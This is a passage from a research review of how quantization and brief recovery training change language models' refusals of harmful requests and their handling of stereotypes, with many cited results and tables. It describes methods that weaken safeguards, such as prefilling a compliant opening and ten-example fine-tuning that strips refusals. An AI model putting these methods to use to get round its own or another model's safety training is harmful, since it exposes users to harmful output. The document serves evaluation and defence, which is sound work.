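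*Jagged Robustness* (2026) also found that different abilities degrade separately. In tests with 300 prompts, a 4-bit integer format made a model comply with more unsafe requests than it had at 16 bits. AWQ did more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions, so testing only that ability would not have shown which build was less safe.

### Many 4-bit builds refuse about as often as before

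Other results are more reassuring. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, from 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, to 1. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies.

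The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that produce a harmful reply. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit version had the same attack success rate as the original or a lower one. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model at full precision, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Kadadekar's results would have suggested much more damage from AWQ than Prasad and Pal found. The two studies tested different sets of models, which may explain most of the difference, but they also measured different things. A damaged model that answers a harmful request with repetitive nonsense has not refused, so its refusal rate falls, but it has not given harmful help either, so its attack success rate need not rise. That could explain some of the difference for the Llama 1B builds, though probably not for Mistral 7B, whose ordinary answers were still good.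 Prasad and Pal's design also cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the bit width, because all their 8-bit builds used GPTQ and all their 4-bit builds used AWQ.

Kaya describes a larger audit that covered 66 quantized variants and checked an automated judge against human labels. No method was consistently the safest. A method that does well on one model or benchmark may do badly on another, so Kadadekar's poor results for AWQ and good results for Q4_K_M may not hold for other models or benchmarks.

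Prasad and Pal found that quantization and higher temperature together generally did about as much harm as the sum of their separate effects, or less. But higher temperatures made individual decisions much less predictable. Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53% at temperature 1 in vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate had changed little. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of random variation in refusals, found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The share of prompts on which the model's decision flipped rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

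When two builds are compared using one reply per prompt at a high temperature, some of the differences would also have appeared between two runs of the same build. Many studies avoid this problem by testing at temperature 0, but many people use models at higher temperatures, where a single reply is a poor guide to what the model will do next time.

### Ten training examples can do more harm than rounding

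Some quantization methods also train the model briefly to recover accuracy lost to rounding. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how the data used in this training affects safety. They used three of these methods (AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA) to make 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct.

For each method, the researchers tried three datasets of about ten examples each. The first contained ordinary conversations. The second paired harmless instructions with replies designed to make the model more compliant, often through role-play. The third contained harmful requests with harmful answers. The researchers then measured how often the models complied with requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Before quantization, Llama 2 complied with 0.3% of them. The table shows the percentages after quantization.

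| Method | Bits | Ordinary conversations | Compliance examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 8 | 17.1 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| AQLM | 4 | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 8 | 15.1 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 4 | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA | 8 | 41.7 | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| QLoRA | 4 | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

Ten bad examples were enough to remove most of Llama 2's refusals, and even ordinary conversations weakened them considerably. Gemma showed the same pattern. Its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to between 18% and 39% with ordinary conversations, and to between 50% and 70% with the other two datasets. Some figures in the paper's text and table differ by more than 10 points, but both show the same overall pattern.

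The 8-bit versions were almost as bad as the 4-bit ones. If rounding had caused most of the damage, halving the number of bits should have made a much bigger difference. The training is a more likely cause, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even light fine-tuning can weaken the safety of a well-behaved model at full precision. Their results are therefore weak evidence about rounding alone, but they matter to people who download quantized models, because a file's name may give its format and bit width without showing that the model was also trained, or on what data.

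Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which doesn't retrain the model. For this test they raised the temperature to 0.95, which by itself makes Llama 2 much easier to attack. The attack success rate was 29.8% before quantization, 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits, so AWQ added about 13 points at 4 bits. The paper lists the 42.4% beside the results for the other methods, but it should be compared with the 29.8%, not the 0.3% baseline.

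### A steady refusal rate can hide changed answers

A refusal rate can also stay the same while many individual answers change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* contains the clearest examples. It tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, rounding only the cache and running the models at temperature 0. An automated classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not. Two people labelled 200 of the replies, and the classifier matched their agreed labels 94% of the time.

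The table shows results for seven of the models on 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The last column gives the share of the original model's refusals that became compliance when the model used a 4-bit cache.

| Model | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache (%) | 8-bit (%) | 4-bit (%) | 2-bit (%) | Refusals lost at 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 13.4 | 0.4 |
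| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 34.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5 | 36.2 | 38.4 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 63.4 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 50.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5 | 62.8 | 18.1 | 18.4 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.9 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 |

Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points at 4 bits, from 35.6% (114 of 320 requests) to 33.4% (107 requests). But the quantized version answered 23 requests that the original had refused, and refused 16 that the original had answered. The two versions were therefore judged differently on 39 of the 320 requests, a label change rate of 12%. Mixtral's overall refusal rate rose slightly, although it stopped refusing nearly a sixth of the requests it had originally refused.

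Kaya found that even 8-bit rounding of the weights changed the label on between 3% and 10% of prompts, while the overall rates moved by about one point at most. That test deliberately pushed models close to the border between refusing and complying, where a tiny error can change an early word and therefore the rest of the reply. If a developer has certified that a model refuses a particular request, such as one for a specific poison, the overall rate cannot show that the quantized version refuses it too. The changes may largely cancel out in the overall level of risk.

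The KV cache paper's main measure counts the refusals that a model loses but not the ones it gains, so random changes in both directions still look like harm. The abstract highlights that Mistral 7B loses 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while its perplexity hardly rises. That figure comes from AdvBench, where the model lost 50 of its 328 refusals but gained 44 new ones. Its refusal rate therefore fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, which is a small change to call a "collapse".

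With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 99% to 10%. But its perplexity also rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, so it could barely predict ordinary text. In a separate test, the classifier counted 97% of its replies to harmless prompts as refusals. If a company served this version, users would complain about its replies long before anyone ran a safety test.

At 2 bits, all eleven models lost about half or more of their HarmBench refusals, and their perplexity rose roughly tenfold or more. Better rounding can prevent some of this damage. The KIVI method uses a separate rounding step for each channel of the stored keys, where a channel is one position in a key's list of numbers. With KIVI at 2 bits, Gemma 2 9B lost 2.9% of its AdvBench refusals instead of 91.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 17.6% instead of 58.1%.

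### Can the lost refusals be restored?

Chen and colleagues built a repair method called Q-resafe. It uses the original model to help create examples of safe behaviour, then trains the quantized model to prefer them over worse answers. To avoid damaging the model's other abilities, it changes only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that it brought the quantized models' safety back in line with the originals, with little loss of usefulness.

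The KV cache paper describes a way to restore refusals without training. The method rounds the cache one layer at a time and counts the lost refusals to find which layers are sensitive. Depending on the result, it either keeps the most sensitive layers at 16 bits or splits the cached numbers into groups of 64, each with its own rounding step. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one GPU.

For Qwen2.5 7B with a 4-bit cache, keeping the first two layers at 16 bits reduced the share of AdvBench refusals lost from 90.3% to 1.9% and made the cache 7% larger. For Gemma 2 9B with a 2-bit cache, using the smaller groups reduced the share from 92.0% to 2.7%. With the fixes swapped, Qwen would still have lost 88.2% of its refusals and Gemma 79.2%. For Mistral 7B, the best fix only halved the losses, from 15.2% to 7.3%.

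A repaired model is a new version and needs its own tests. Twagirayezu and Mitra tried two ways to recover the medical accuracy that models had lost when quantized to 4 bits. Both raised scores on one medical exam and lowered them on another. A safety repair could have similar side effects on behaviour that nobody checked.

### Results at 8, 4 and 2 bits

The studies mostly agree that plain 8-bit rounding has little effect on refusal. Judged refusal rates changed by at most 2.6 points in Kadadekar's Q8_0 files, and Twagirayezu and Mitra consider 8-bit GPTQ broadly safe for clinical use. But *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured a 3% to 7% drop in the safety scores of 8-bit reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The paper does not consider this drop significant, and it found a larger one at 4 bits.

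"8-bit" can also refer to different formats. In simulations with evenly spaced 8-bit values in the cache, Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.2% of its refusals. When the KV cache researchers ran the same model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, they used 8-bit floating-point formats, which use some of their bits to cover a wide range of sizes and so have fewer left for precision. The model lost 7.1% of its refusals with one such format and 30.3% with another. Customers therefore can't tell what to expect from a host that reports only an "8-bit cache".

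At 4 bits, whether refusal changes depends on the model and the quantization method, and you can't tell which builds have a problem from their bit width or a good quality score. Simple 2-bit rounding of the cache usually does serious harm, but the evidence on 2-bit weights is more mixed. Kadadekar's Q2_K files, which use about 3 bits per weight, changed judged refusal by up to 16 points, and three of the six files failed the safety checks.

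Rounding may affect refusals less in larger models. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5 72B lost 1.4% of its HarmBench refusals, while the 7B version lost 85.5%. Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, also kept far more of its refusals than Mistral 7B. But these models differ in more than size, and the 72B model still lost 91.6% of its refusals at 2 bits.

Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion weights, and the largest in the KV cache study has 72 billion. The largest open models are far bigger. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. Independent tests of models above 100 billion weights are hard to find, so the results for small models may not apply to the systems that most people use through large services.

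Developers could fill this gap by testing their own quantized releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the developer's Beam model on the same safety tests, which the system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't do for their models. The three versions refused or redirected 88.9%, 89.7% and 88.5% of harmful requests respectively. They complied with 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.1% of harmless ones, so the quantized versions didn't keep their refusal rates up by refusing more harmless requests. These rates combine all kinds of harm and could hide changes in both directions, as Mistral 7B's did. They also apply only to the developer's own builds, and a 4-bit copy that someone else makes with another method could behave differently.

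Most of these tests consist of a single request and reply, usually in English, whereas a real attacker can keep rephrasing and arguing. The KV cache study also included some longer conversations. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B lost 75% of its refusals in them, while Mistral 7B lost none, even though it had lost 15.2% on AdvBench's single requests. Single-turn results may therefore be a poor guide to longer conversations.

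Another weakness of these studies is that automated judges label most of the replies and can miss harmful ones. In one of Kaya's tests, the judge found harmful content in 21% of the replies from Qwen2.5 3B, while labelling by hand gave an estimate of 38%. If a judge missed the same share of harmful replies from both versions, the comparison would still point in the right direction but would understate the size of the change. The judge probably understated it here. At 4 bits, harmful replies increased by 6 percentage points according to the judge's labels and by 19 according to the hand labels, with a wide margin of error from 6 to 33.

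## Why does the same compression weaken refusal in one model and strengthen it in another?

A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "I can't" will usually go on to refuse, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" will usually go on to help. Qi and colleagues (2025), whom Kaya cites, found that refusal depends largely on these first few tokens. In Kaya's own data, Llama-3.2-3B at full precision gave harmful replies to 6.4% of 562 harmful requests. That rate rose to 29.0% when the first two tokens of a compliant reply were supplied, and to 30.6% with eight.

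Rounding can also change a whole reply by changing its opening. Before writing each token, a model gives every possible token a score, and at temperature 0 it picks the highest. Suppose the best token for starting a refusal leads the best token for starting to comply by 0.2, and rounding reduces that lead by 0.3. The complying token is now ahead by 0.1, so the model complies. If the refusing token had led by 3, it would still lead by 2.7 after the same error, and the model would still refuse.

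The scores have hardly changed. If these were the only two possible openings, a lead of 0.2 would mean a 55% chance of refusing, and a lead of −0.1 would mean 47.5%. But at temperature 0 the model always picks the higher-scoring opening, so this small change determines whether it refuses.

The effect on the refusal rate depends on how many requests are close calls. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests. Refusal leads by less than 0.3 on 20 of those, and compliance leads by less than 0.3 on 10 of the requests the model answers. If rounding lowers refusal's lead by 0.3 on every request, the model refuses only 60. If rounding raises it by 0.3, the model refuses 90. If rounding raises it for half of each group and lowers it for the other half, the model loses 10 refusals and gains 5, so it refuses 75. Errors that are equally likely to go either way can therefore still change the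 rate a little when the close calls are split unevenly between refusals and answers.

Rounding does seem to change mostly close calls, although much of the evidence comes from decisions other than refusal. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested reward models, which score answers so that software can pick the better one. If rounding shifts the lead by a random amount of typical size σ, the chance that a decision with an original lead of m will flip is

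P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. With σ at 0.3, a lead of 0.2 flips about 25% of the time, a lead of 0.6 about 2%, and a lead of 3 almost never. In 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, at least 89% of the flips occurred where the original lead was below 2σ. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) likewise found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

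The size of a lead shows which replies are at risk, but not why quantization would make one model refuse less and another more.

### How a rounding error gets its sign

Each weight's rounding error has its own small effect on the lead. When the errors are small, the total effect is roughly the sum of every error (e) multiplied by the lead's sensitivity to that weight (g):

change in lead ≈ e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + e₃g₃ + …

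The first section's example used four weights, 0.70, −0.30, 0.12 and 0.04. Rounding them to the nearest 0.1 leaves the first two unchanged and produces errors of −0.02 and −0.04 in the others. The lead's sensitivities to the four weights, also invented for this example, are 3, −6, 5 and 5. The table shows how the rounding errors change the lead, and how it would change if someone tampered with them.

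| Version | Weights | Change in refusal's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded normally | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Errors reversed | 0.70, −0.30, 0.14, 0.08 | +0.30 |
| Errors halved | 0.70, −0.30, 0.11, 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Errors doubled | 0.70, −0.30, 0.08, −0.04 | −0.60 |
| Errors moved to the first two weights | 0.66, −0.32, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.00 |

Suppose another model has the same weights, but its last two sensitivities are both −5. The same rounding raises refusal's lead by 0.3 and makes the model refuse more. The rounding rule doesn't depend on how the weights affect refusal, so it isn't biased toward either outcome. Two quantization methods can also push the same model in opposite directions, because they leave different errors in its weights.

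This arithmetic is an approximation, because a real model has billions of weights whose effects interact. Kaya tested three predictions that follow from it: reversing the errors should reverse the shift, scaling them should scale it, and shuffling them should give unpredictable shifts that average near zero.

### Two opposite shifts in three small models

Kaya studied Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, all chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, on a single Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. Kaya pre-registered the main tests, writing them down with their decision rules before collecting the data. The plan is in a private repository with dated entries, not in a public registry, so outsiders have to ask for its history.

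In the study, each original model and its quantized builds received the same prompts at temperature 0. In the "forced start" setting, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. In the "free start" setting, they received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply. A judge model labelled whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

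Kaya also needed to know how much the labels change when nothing important has changed. Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text, so the software added no variation. The null comparison was an 8-bit build, where any real effect should be close to zero. It predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, but only 7% to 35% of its forced-start replies matched the original's token for token. As the previous section described, up to a tenth of the labels changed while the overall rates barely moved. Showing that 4-bit rounding weakened refusal therefore requires a shift in the rate that doesn't also appear in the 8-bit build, not just a changed label on one prompt.

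The table shows these shifts in percentage points. A positive number means more compliance.

| Model | Forced start, 8-bit | Forced start, 4-bit | Free start, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only two of the 4-bit shifts were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and they went in opposite directions. With a forced start, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original (95% interval for the shift: +2.8 to +9.8 points). With a free start, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, compared with 45.0% for the original (95% interval: −14.0 to −6.2 points). The 8-bit Llama's compliance rate on the same jailbreaks was only 1.3 points lower than the original's.

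The Qwen3-4B result shows why held-out prompts matter. On the 200 jailbreaks Kaya used to develop the test, the model's 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On 400 new ones, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant. Llama's drop also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but remained significant.

The 4-bit build of Llama also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, while its refusals of plain harmless requests hardly changed. This suggests that the build became more cautious about a style of prompt but no better at recognising harm, so rounding may not have made it safer. Kaya had not registered the comparison on jailbreak-style requests in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

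Compression can also increase needless refusals in one model and reduce them in another. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the refusal rate on 250 safe prompts by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered it by 15.2 points in the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across all the models in the study, the average rate rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%, so the average doesn't show the large changes in individual models.

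When Kaya started each reply to the same jailbreaks with "Sure, here is", Llama's shift almost vanished, to −1.3 points. Llama's extra caution therefore seems to affect how it opens a reply, as the first-token account predicts. Qwen2.5-3B is harder to explain because it showed no shift on those prompts even with the forced opening. Its weakness may need a more strongly compliant opening, or may appear only with certain requests.

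### Reversing, scaling and shuffling the error

To separate the size of the rounding error from its pattern, Kaya subtracted the original weights from the 4-bit weights and built new models from the difference. Kaya reversed every error in one model, as in the invented table above, and halved or doubled the errors in others. In three more, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and in another three, replaced them with random noise of the same overall size.

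| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The results fit the simple arithmetic surprisingly well. Both shifts changed sign when the errors did, and grew almost in proportion to the errors' size. Shuffled and random errors of the same size had very little effect on average, so size alone doesn't explain why Llama became more cautious. Kaya concludes that the shifts come from the specific rounding error.

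I would be wrong to treat the reversed builds as proof on their own, since neither differed significantly from its original.

The clear difference between each reversed build and the real 4-bit one is the stronger evidence. Six shuffled or random versions per model are also a small sample, and their results varied widely. Llama's ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and its three shuffled versions averaged −4.8, almost half the real shift. Some of Llama's caution may therefore come from something that shuffling preserves, such as the sizes of the errors within each group.

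*Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that comparing rounding with a single sample of random noise can be misleading. On multiple-choice questions, a model with 0.6 billion weights scored 35.1% after 4-bit rounding. With random noise of equal strength, it scored 38.6% in one attempt and 33.4% in another, so whether rounding looked worse or better than noise depended on the attempt.

### Bit width and quality do not predict the shift

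Kaya also tested other 4-bit formats in the two settings that had produced a shift. The table shows the results alongside each build's size and its loss in general quality, measured by how much worse it predicts the original model's replies to harmless prompts. A loss of 0.144 means the build gives each token about 13% less probability on average. Dashes mark missing or incomparable figures.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B: loss | Qwen2.5-3B: shift | Llama-3.2-3B: loss | Llama-3.2-3B: shift |
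|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | – | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |

Of the formats tested, MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions the most but didn't significantly shift its refusals, while it made Llama much more cautious. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen's shift and none of Llama's, although it uses the same number of bits as the default format. Extra bits also don't explain why Q4_K_M didn't change Qwen's refusal rate, since another build with 5.00 bits per weight shifted it by 4.1 points.

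An ordinary quality check could easily miss these changes. With rounding errors halved, Llama's prediction loss was only 0.005, but its jailbreak compliance rate had already fallen by 5.8 points. Kaya didn't run standard benchmarks in mathematics or general knowledge, so this result covers only checks of prediction quality.

A safety result for one build of a model may not hold for another, even if both were compressed with the same method. In Kadadekar's audit, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B refused 20.9 percentage points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's GPTQ build of the same model complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts, which may explain much of the contradiction. But the sample text and settings used for GPTQ also vary between builds, so the two builds contain different quantization errors.

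### Random noise and shrinking leads

Razan and Shivam (2026) tried to predict flips without measuring each build's errors. They compared random noise in the weights with real 4-bit rounding and looked at the lead on the first token. According to Kaya's summary, the noise model predicted too few flips, but the refusals with the smallest leads were the ones that broke.

The bell-curve formula has had mixed success elsewhere. It predicted too many flips for ordinary reward models in all 30 of Shewale and colleagues' combinations, but sometimes predicted far too few for chat models acting as judges. Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6% of its verdicts under one 4-bit method, though the formula predicted 23.6%. Some flips occurred at leads of three to five times σ, where random noise should almost never cause one. Real rounding errors evidently shift some decisions much more than random noise of the same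 typical size would.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose a different mechanism. According to Kaya, they studied sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks leads rather than adding random noise to them, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on small decision-making models, describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear, meaning every lead is multiplied by about the same factor.

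Shrinking refusal's lead over compliance can't by itself turn a refusal into compliance, because a lead of 0.2 multiplied by 0.8 is still positive, but it can make the refusal easier to overturn. A lead of 0.35 stays positive after an error of −0.3, but if it first shrinks to 0.28, the same error makes it negative. A model might therefore lose refusals from shrinkage and errors combined, even if the errors are equally likely to go in either direction.

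Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. Where the top two tokens were close, the typical copy reduced the top token's lead 50.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as random noise would. This is only weak evidence against the idea that compression shrinks leads, because multiplying a small lead by 0.8 barely changes it. The study also covers token choices in general, not refusals.

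Llama's 4-bit build became more cautious, while its reversed version leaned toward less caution. The specific pattern of errors seems to matter here, since neither random noise nor shrinkage explains the difference.

### Inside the model, refusal looks almost unchanged

At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones, which gives a direction in the space of possible states. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction of this kind controls refusal in many chat models. Removing it makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

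This direction survives quantization fairly well. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found the most effective direction at the same layer and token position in 8-bit and AWQ versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as in the originals. The direction had moved in four of the five models they compressed by pruning, which sets less important weights to zero.

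Kadadekar compared the directions before and after quantization using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, even those whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 50 percentage points, so it did not distinguish the builds with dangerous losses from the others.

A similarity of 0.97 is less close than it sounds, since it corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that the direction is itself estimated from a limited number of prompts. In unquantized Qwen2.5-1.5B, two estimates from separate halves of the same data had a similarity of only 0.978 to 0.994. Readers therefore can't interpret a published figure without knowing the number of prompts. In Varshney's test, the direction in a simulated 4-bit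 copy had a similarity of 0.965 to the original, below the 0.980 that sampling error alone would produce, so it had turned slightly. Varshney detected no movement at 8 bits.

Even if rounding preserved the direction perfectly, the model's behaviour could still change, because rounding can change how far the model's state lies along that direction. Kaya measured this position just before the reply continued. The real 4-bit error moved Qwen2.5-3B's state away from refusal by 0.80 units and Llama's towards refusal by 0.13, which matches the change in behaviour. Reversing the errors moved both states the other way.

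The measurement doesn't predict which builds will change in compliance. Random noise moved Qwen's state 0.66 units away from refusal and MXFP4 moved it 0.61, but neither made the model significantly more compliant. Doubling Llama's rounding errors produced the largest drop in compliance, even though it moved the state away from refusal. Kaya describes the analysis as correlational, and a position along one direction clearly leaves out something that affects compliance.

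Other internal measurements are also poor predictors of lost refusals. Kadadekar identified "safety-associated" neurons, the 5% in each tested layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, so rounding might be expected to disturb refusal. But the excess appeared across the quantized builds generally, whether or not they had lost refusals. Uncertainty about the first token was no better a predictor. According to Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, AWQ raised it and GPTQ lowered it, yet both methods produced builds that refused much less.

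For the KV cache, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* proposes a more specific explanation, in which the collapse of refusals depends on whether the channels that carry refusal overlap with a model's outliers. In one of the three failure modes it describes, outliers force a rounding step too wide for the smaller values that carry refusal. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* predicts that giving each channel its own rounding step should preserve refusals to the extent that it reduces error in the channels that matter for safety. Overlap with outliers could explain why refusals collapse in one model and not another, but it is less useful for explaining why a model starts to refuse more.

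### Larger models may have fewer close calls

Kaya and Kadadekar each tested only small models, so neither study shows what happens in a model a hundred times larger. In Shewale and colleagues' tests of one family of reward models, the share of decisions with a lead below 2σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion. If the margin account is right and refusals follow the same trend, rounding should flip fewer of them in large models.

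That assumption is far from certain, because reward models compare finished answers, and nobody in these studies measured refusal's lead in a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Also, an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works is in effect searching for a close call, and a large model may have plenty of those among jailbreaks even if it has few among ordinary requests. Shewale and colleagues saw something similar in a small reward model, which changed 12% to 13% of its decisions on deliberately misleading comparisons and only a few percent on easy ones.

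Kaya also did not test native 4-bit models, which include some of the largest open models, such as Kimi K3. The experiment shows that ordinary 4-bit rounding can weaken or strengthen refusal in small models, but no one has measured how often it does so in large ones, or by how much.

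## Which safety changes do refusal tests miss?

A quantized model can refuse as many harmful requests as the original but write more biased articles or make more mistakes as an agent. People seldom check for this. Evaluations of quantized models rely almost entirely on accuracy and perplexity, as Rababah, Akcora and Leung point out in *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026). Researchers have studied how quantization affects bias in some depth, but they have run only a few experiments on agents and barely looked at deception.

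### Stereotypes in long answers

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tests whether quantized models still object to a stereotype when asked to write about it. The study covers Qwen3.6-27B at eight precision levels and Gemma-4-31B at six, from 16 bits down to just over 2. It also includes Bonsai-27B, a version of Qwen3.6-27B that another company retrained to work with 1-bit weights. In one test, the models had to continue 160 articles that opened with a stereotype, such as a complaint that atheist parents raise children without morals.

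A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled five answers to each prompt. Ferrara counts an answer as a rebuttal if it challenges or corrects the stereotype, or declines to continue the article. At 16 bits, 85.6% of Qwen's answers and 63.4% of Gemma's were rebuttals. These shares changed by at most 4.4 points between 8.5 and 4.0 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below. The table shows changes from the 16-bit version in percentage points, with Bonsai compared to Qwen.

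| Build | Bits per weight | Rebuttals, all answers | Answers that only repeat the opening (%) | Rebuttals, remaining answers | Endorsements, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Q3 | 4.31 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Gemma Q3 | 4.01 | +4.4 | 0.0 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| Qwen IQ2 | 2.79 | −24.8 | 26.1 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen IQ1_M | 2.27 | −53.7 | 53.0 | −19.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma IQ2 | 2.22 | −27.6 | 0.1 | −27.5 | +16.9 |
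| Bonsai | 1.13 | −28.4 | 5.6 | −25.0 | +20.4 |

The two smallest Qwen builds often repeated the opening and stopped, which a user would notice at once. Gemma and Bonsai kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often. Bonsai did so in 28.1% of its answers, compared with 7.7% for the 16-bit Qwen. Gemma's increase is less certain, because it was 16.9 points with the first judge but 5.0 with a second, Google's Gemini.

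Bonsai and Gemma also lost different kinds of rebuttal. Bonsai declined to continue these articles in only 2.9% of answers, down from 26.1%, even though it still refused 98.8% of a standard list of harmful requests. Gemma declined nearly as often as before but wrote far fewer corrections.

Ferrara also ran the usual short tests, which measure refusals of harmful requests, mistaken refusals of harmless ones, and bias on multiple-choice questions. Bonsai lost 7.7 points on the multiple-choice test. The smallest Gemma build's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 5.7 points on one list and 3.1 points on another. These drops are small compared with the fall of at least 25 points in both builds' rebuttal rates, and they concern other behaviours. The 2.27-bit Qwen build's problems were easier to detect, since it lost 20 points on the multiple-choice test. The 2.79-bit Qwen build passed every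 test, although a quarter of its articles were just repetition.

The study included no builds between 2.79 and 4.01 bits per weight, so it can't show where the decline begins. File names are a poor guide to precision, because the two "3-bit" files actually store 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight. The two judges, Claude and Gemini, also overstate how often models object. They put the rebuttal rate at 76% and 63%, while a person's labels for a sample of 80 answers implied a rate of 47%. The drop below 2.8 bits remains when only answers that both judges called rebuttals are counted, but its size ranges from 12.5 to 44.4 points.

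### Ferrara's earlier figures

Ferrara described the work differently in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), an August article for Tech Policy Press. According to the article, compressed models produce stereotypes without being asked for them in about one in four open-ended answers, while passing the standard safety checks. The same figure appears in the abstract of the July version of *QuantiBias* (2026).

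The current paper shows that most of the problem behind the "one in four" figure existed before compression. On a second test set of 320 requests for advice, stories and posts in eight languages, the 16-bit Qwen model endorsed the stereotype in 27% to 30% of its answers, depending on the judge. No quantized build had a clear increase of 3 points or more on these requests.

The two accounts also disagree about file labels. According to the article, labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. In the current paper's measurements, labels overstate it, with files storing up to 44% more bits per weight than their names suggest. The current figures are the better guide because the paper compares each build with its own full-precision version and reports its measured size.

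### Different effects on different groups and languages

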